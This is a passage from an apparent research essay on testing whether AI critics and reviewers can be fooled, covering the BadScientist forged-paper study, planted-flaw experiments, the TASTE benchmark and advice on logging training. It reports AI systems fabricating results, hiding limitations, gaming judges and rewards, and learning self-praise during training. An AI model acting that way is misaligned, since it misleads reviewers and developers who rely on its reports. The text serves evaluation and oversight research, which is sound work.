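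*BadScientist* measures the false acceptance rate for complete forgeries, but it can't show how much the invented results helped each paper, because there is no honest version to compare it with. GPT-5's fluent writing may account for some of the acceptances. On the other hand, the forger received no reviews, and it might have done even better with feedback after each draft, as in the rewriting experiments.

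### Varying the flaw and the presentation together

Yang and colleagues changed the presentation without planting flaws, while Dycke and Gurevych planted flaws but tried only harmless changes of presentation. A better experiment would do both. Researchers could take a set of sound papers, plant a flaw in a copy of each, and have an AI assistant prepare all of them for review. The critics' pass rates would then give all four values:

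| | Before preparation | After preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound papers | s₀ | s₁ |
| Flawed papers | f₀ | f₁ |

The assistant might also notice a flaw and repair it. The researchers know where every flaw was, so they could count the repairs. Repaired papers should count towards a rise in p, and only papers that are still flawed should count towards f₁.

This experiment could be small and still detect serious harm. If preparation raises the false acceptance rate from 30% to 70%, about two dozen flawed papers in each group are enough for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Detecting a rise in correctness from 60% to 65% would take nearly 1,500 checked claims in each group. An evaluator with time to check only 50 claims can easily miss a real improvement in correctness, but should notice if critics have started to accept most of the wrong ones.

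### Better critics and later outcomes

Researchers don't always have to plant flaws, because a better critic can find some of the existing ones. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study of rubrics, three stronger judges rejected most of the new credit that a weak grader gave during training. A second critic is most useful when it can do something the first could not, such as run the code, open the cited sources or spend a day on the proof. The reviewers in *BadScientist* could only read the paper. Some of the fabricated papers described their code as forthcoming, and a reviewer who insisted on running it before accepting the paper would have found that none was available.

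A critic stops being independent once somebody starts making choices based on its judgements. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that an independent judge rates highest, the developer has begun to optimise against that judge. The effect is small with ten versions, but it grows with each further round of selection.

Outcomes are harder to dispute. In the RLHF study, the full set of tests exposed wrong programs that had passed every test the evaluators tried. But even a full set can miss a fault, and a scientific replication can fail for reasons unrelated to the original claim. Replications can also take years, and the developer will have trained several more models by then.

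Some outcomes only look like a test of correctness. *TastyBench* tests whether models can predict which research will be useful, as measured by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations. Its developers think this is a decent measure of how much a paper sped up the field, and note that it favours improvements to algorithms and efficiency that many researchers can use. But researchers cite papers that convinced them, so an influential mistake could score higher than a sound negative result.

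*IdeaTaste* (2026) has a similar limitation. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. A proposal that resembles those papers fits the field's interests but isn't necessarily a good idea.

The same team had experts compare proposals without knowing which were AI-written. The AI proposals came closest to the 2026 papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The experts' answers about success are predictions, but an evaluator should still ask about presentation and substance separately, because a single overall score would hide this difference.

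### What happened to the limitations?

The easiest of the five tests is to list a paper's known limitations before anyone revises it. After the revision, a reader who has both versions marks each limitation as repaired with new evidence, still stated, stated more weakly, or removed. Removing a limitation without repairing it is good evidence of pre-emption, even if nobody knows whether the paper's main claim is true.

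A revision can add minor limitations, like the decoys in the study by Yang and colleagues, while playing down serious ones, so counting limitations is not enough. Where a limitation appears also matters. One strategy in *BadScientist* was to leave measures of uncertainty out of the main results table. An honest-looking version would put them in an appendix few people open.

An author who knows about the list can keep every item on it and hide something else. The test also counts all limitations equally unless the reader marks which ones would change the conclusion. It works best when someone other than the author draws up the list before the author starts revising.

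### When nobody knows the right answer

Most of these tests rely on someone knowing, at least for a sample, which claims are correct. Nobody knows this for some of the questions developers care about most. AI safety research, for example, often concerns systems that don't exist yet, so there may be no way to check whether a proposed study is worth doing.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge such proposals, using the preferences of experienced researchers in place of an answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers per question, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart.

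To estimate how well a human expert would do, the team compared these preferences with the scores of researchers who had not been in the same discussion. The scores matched the preferences 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Fable 5, matched the preferred answer on 60% of pairs, and the weakest did so on about 41%.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, and the best of 19 such models would score about 60% on average. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was not just lucky, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. But these tests used the same proposals, so they aren't separate confirmations.

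The 77% measures how often experts agree, not how often they are right. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by keeping only the comparisons where researchers were confident and saw a large difference. That makes the labels more consistent, but if most safety researchers overrate the same technique, a model has to overrate it too to score highly.

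Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of the disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct such mistakes. Another 23% came from different expectations about questions an experiment might settle, such as how well a technique would generalise. In a further 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, and no experiment could show that either was wrong.

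Across all comparisons, agreement was 53% before the discussions and 49% afterwards, but among judgements that researchers made with strong confidence, it rose from 59% to 68%. Perhaps talking to a colleague taught the researchers when to be confident, which is the opposite of what the prosecutor's briefing did to mistaken eyewitnesses. But the confident groups had only 65 to 76 comparisons, so the increase could be due to chance.

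The researchers also had only 90 minutes to assess the proposals for five questions, about six minutes per proposal, and another hour to discuss them. One commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* thought the researchers had too few resources to form a considered opinion. A researcher who spent a week on each proposal might well reach different conclusions, but nobody has measured how different they would be.

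The models' mistakes were partly systematic. They gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to. On 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points. An author who knew this could probably raise a proposal's score by echoing the question more closely, without improving the research. Some models' estimates also changed by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

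A developer who used Fable 5 to choose within pairs like these would disagree with the experts about two times in five. The model could be right in some of those cases, but the benchmark can't identify them.

Running the experiments is one way to find out, and Baig and colleagues note that other researchers have measured research taste by experimental results. Such a test might show that a model is good at predicting what will work but not what experts will like. It is practical only when the experiments are short.

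When no experiment can show which of two proposals is better, planted flaws can still test the judge. Removing the control group from either proposal makes it worse, and a competent judge should notice. Another test is to swap the order of the proposals, which shouldn't change the verdict, whichever proposal is better. Either test can show that a judge is unreliable. Passing both is weaker evidence of reliability, because a judge could spot every missing control group and still have poor judgement about which questions matter.

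### What to log and what to publish

During training, a developer should keep a fixed set of problems with known answers and record p, s and f on it alongside the training reward. If the reward and p rise together while f stays level, training is working. If the reward and f rise while p stays level, the model is learning to get wrong answers accepted, and the developer should stop and look at the outputs. For rubrics, the exploitation rate can be used as a similar warning sign. Developers should run these checks often, because a habit can spread within about 100 training steps, as self-praise did in the CHERRL experiments.

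The log should include the outputs as well as the scores, so that a better critic can mark them again later. It should also record each critic's version, instructions and tools, and every candidate that a program tried, including those it discarded. Without the discarded candidates, nobody can work out how much of a gain came from choosing the luckiest of several scores. The log should track how often answers admit uncertainty or state a limitation, because a fall in either could mean that the answers have improved or that the model has learned to hide problems. The developer should also set aside one judge and one set of planted flaws, use them only at the end, and not use their results to choose between versions of the model.

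An evaluator should publish separate pass rates for correct and wrong claims, not just one average score or accuracy figure. It should give the number of each and explain how the wrong ones were identified. In *BadScientist*, separate acceptance rates for the real and fabricated papers would have shown whether the added integrity check helped. The evaluator should also report how long the critics had, what tools they could use, and whether anyone had already optimised against them.

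Dycke and Gurevych recommend testing AI reviewers on several harmlessly edited versions of each paper and reporting the average. Publishing the spread as well would let readers see whether a half-point gain is larger than the effect of a harmless edit, such as switching to American spelling.

For conferences, Jiang and colleagues recommend logging all of an AI reviewer's inputs and outputs, and requiring a senior reviewer to approve any flagged paper before acceptance. They also suggest monitoring wrong flags and letting authors appeal, since a detector may mistake unfamiliar English for a sign of fabrication. These safeguards take reviewers' time, and at o3's error rate they would have to re-examine nearly half of all genuine papers.

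Evaluators shouldn't publish every test item, because developers could then train on them. They can release enough examples for others to judge whether the planted flaws are realistic, and keep the rest to test later models. Baig and colleagues share their benchmark with AI safety researchers on request.
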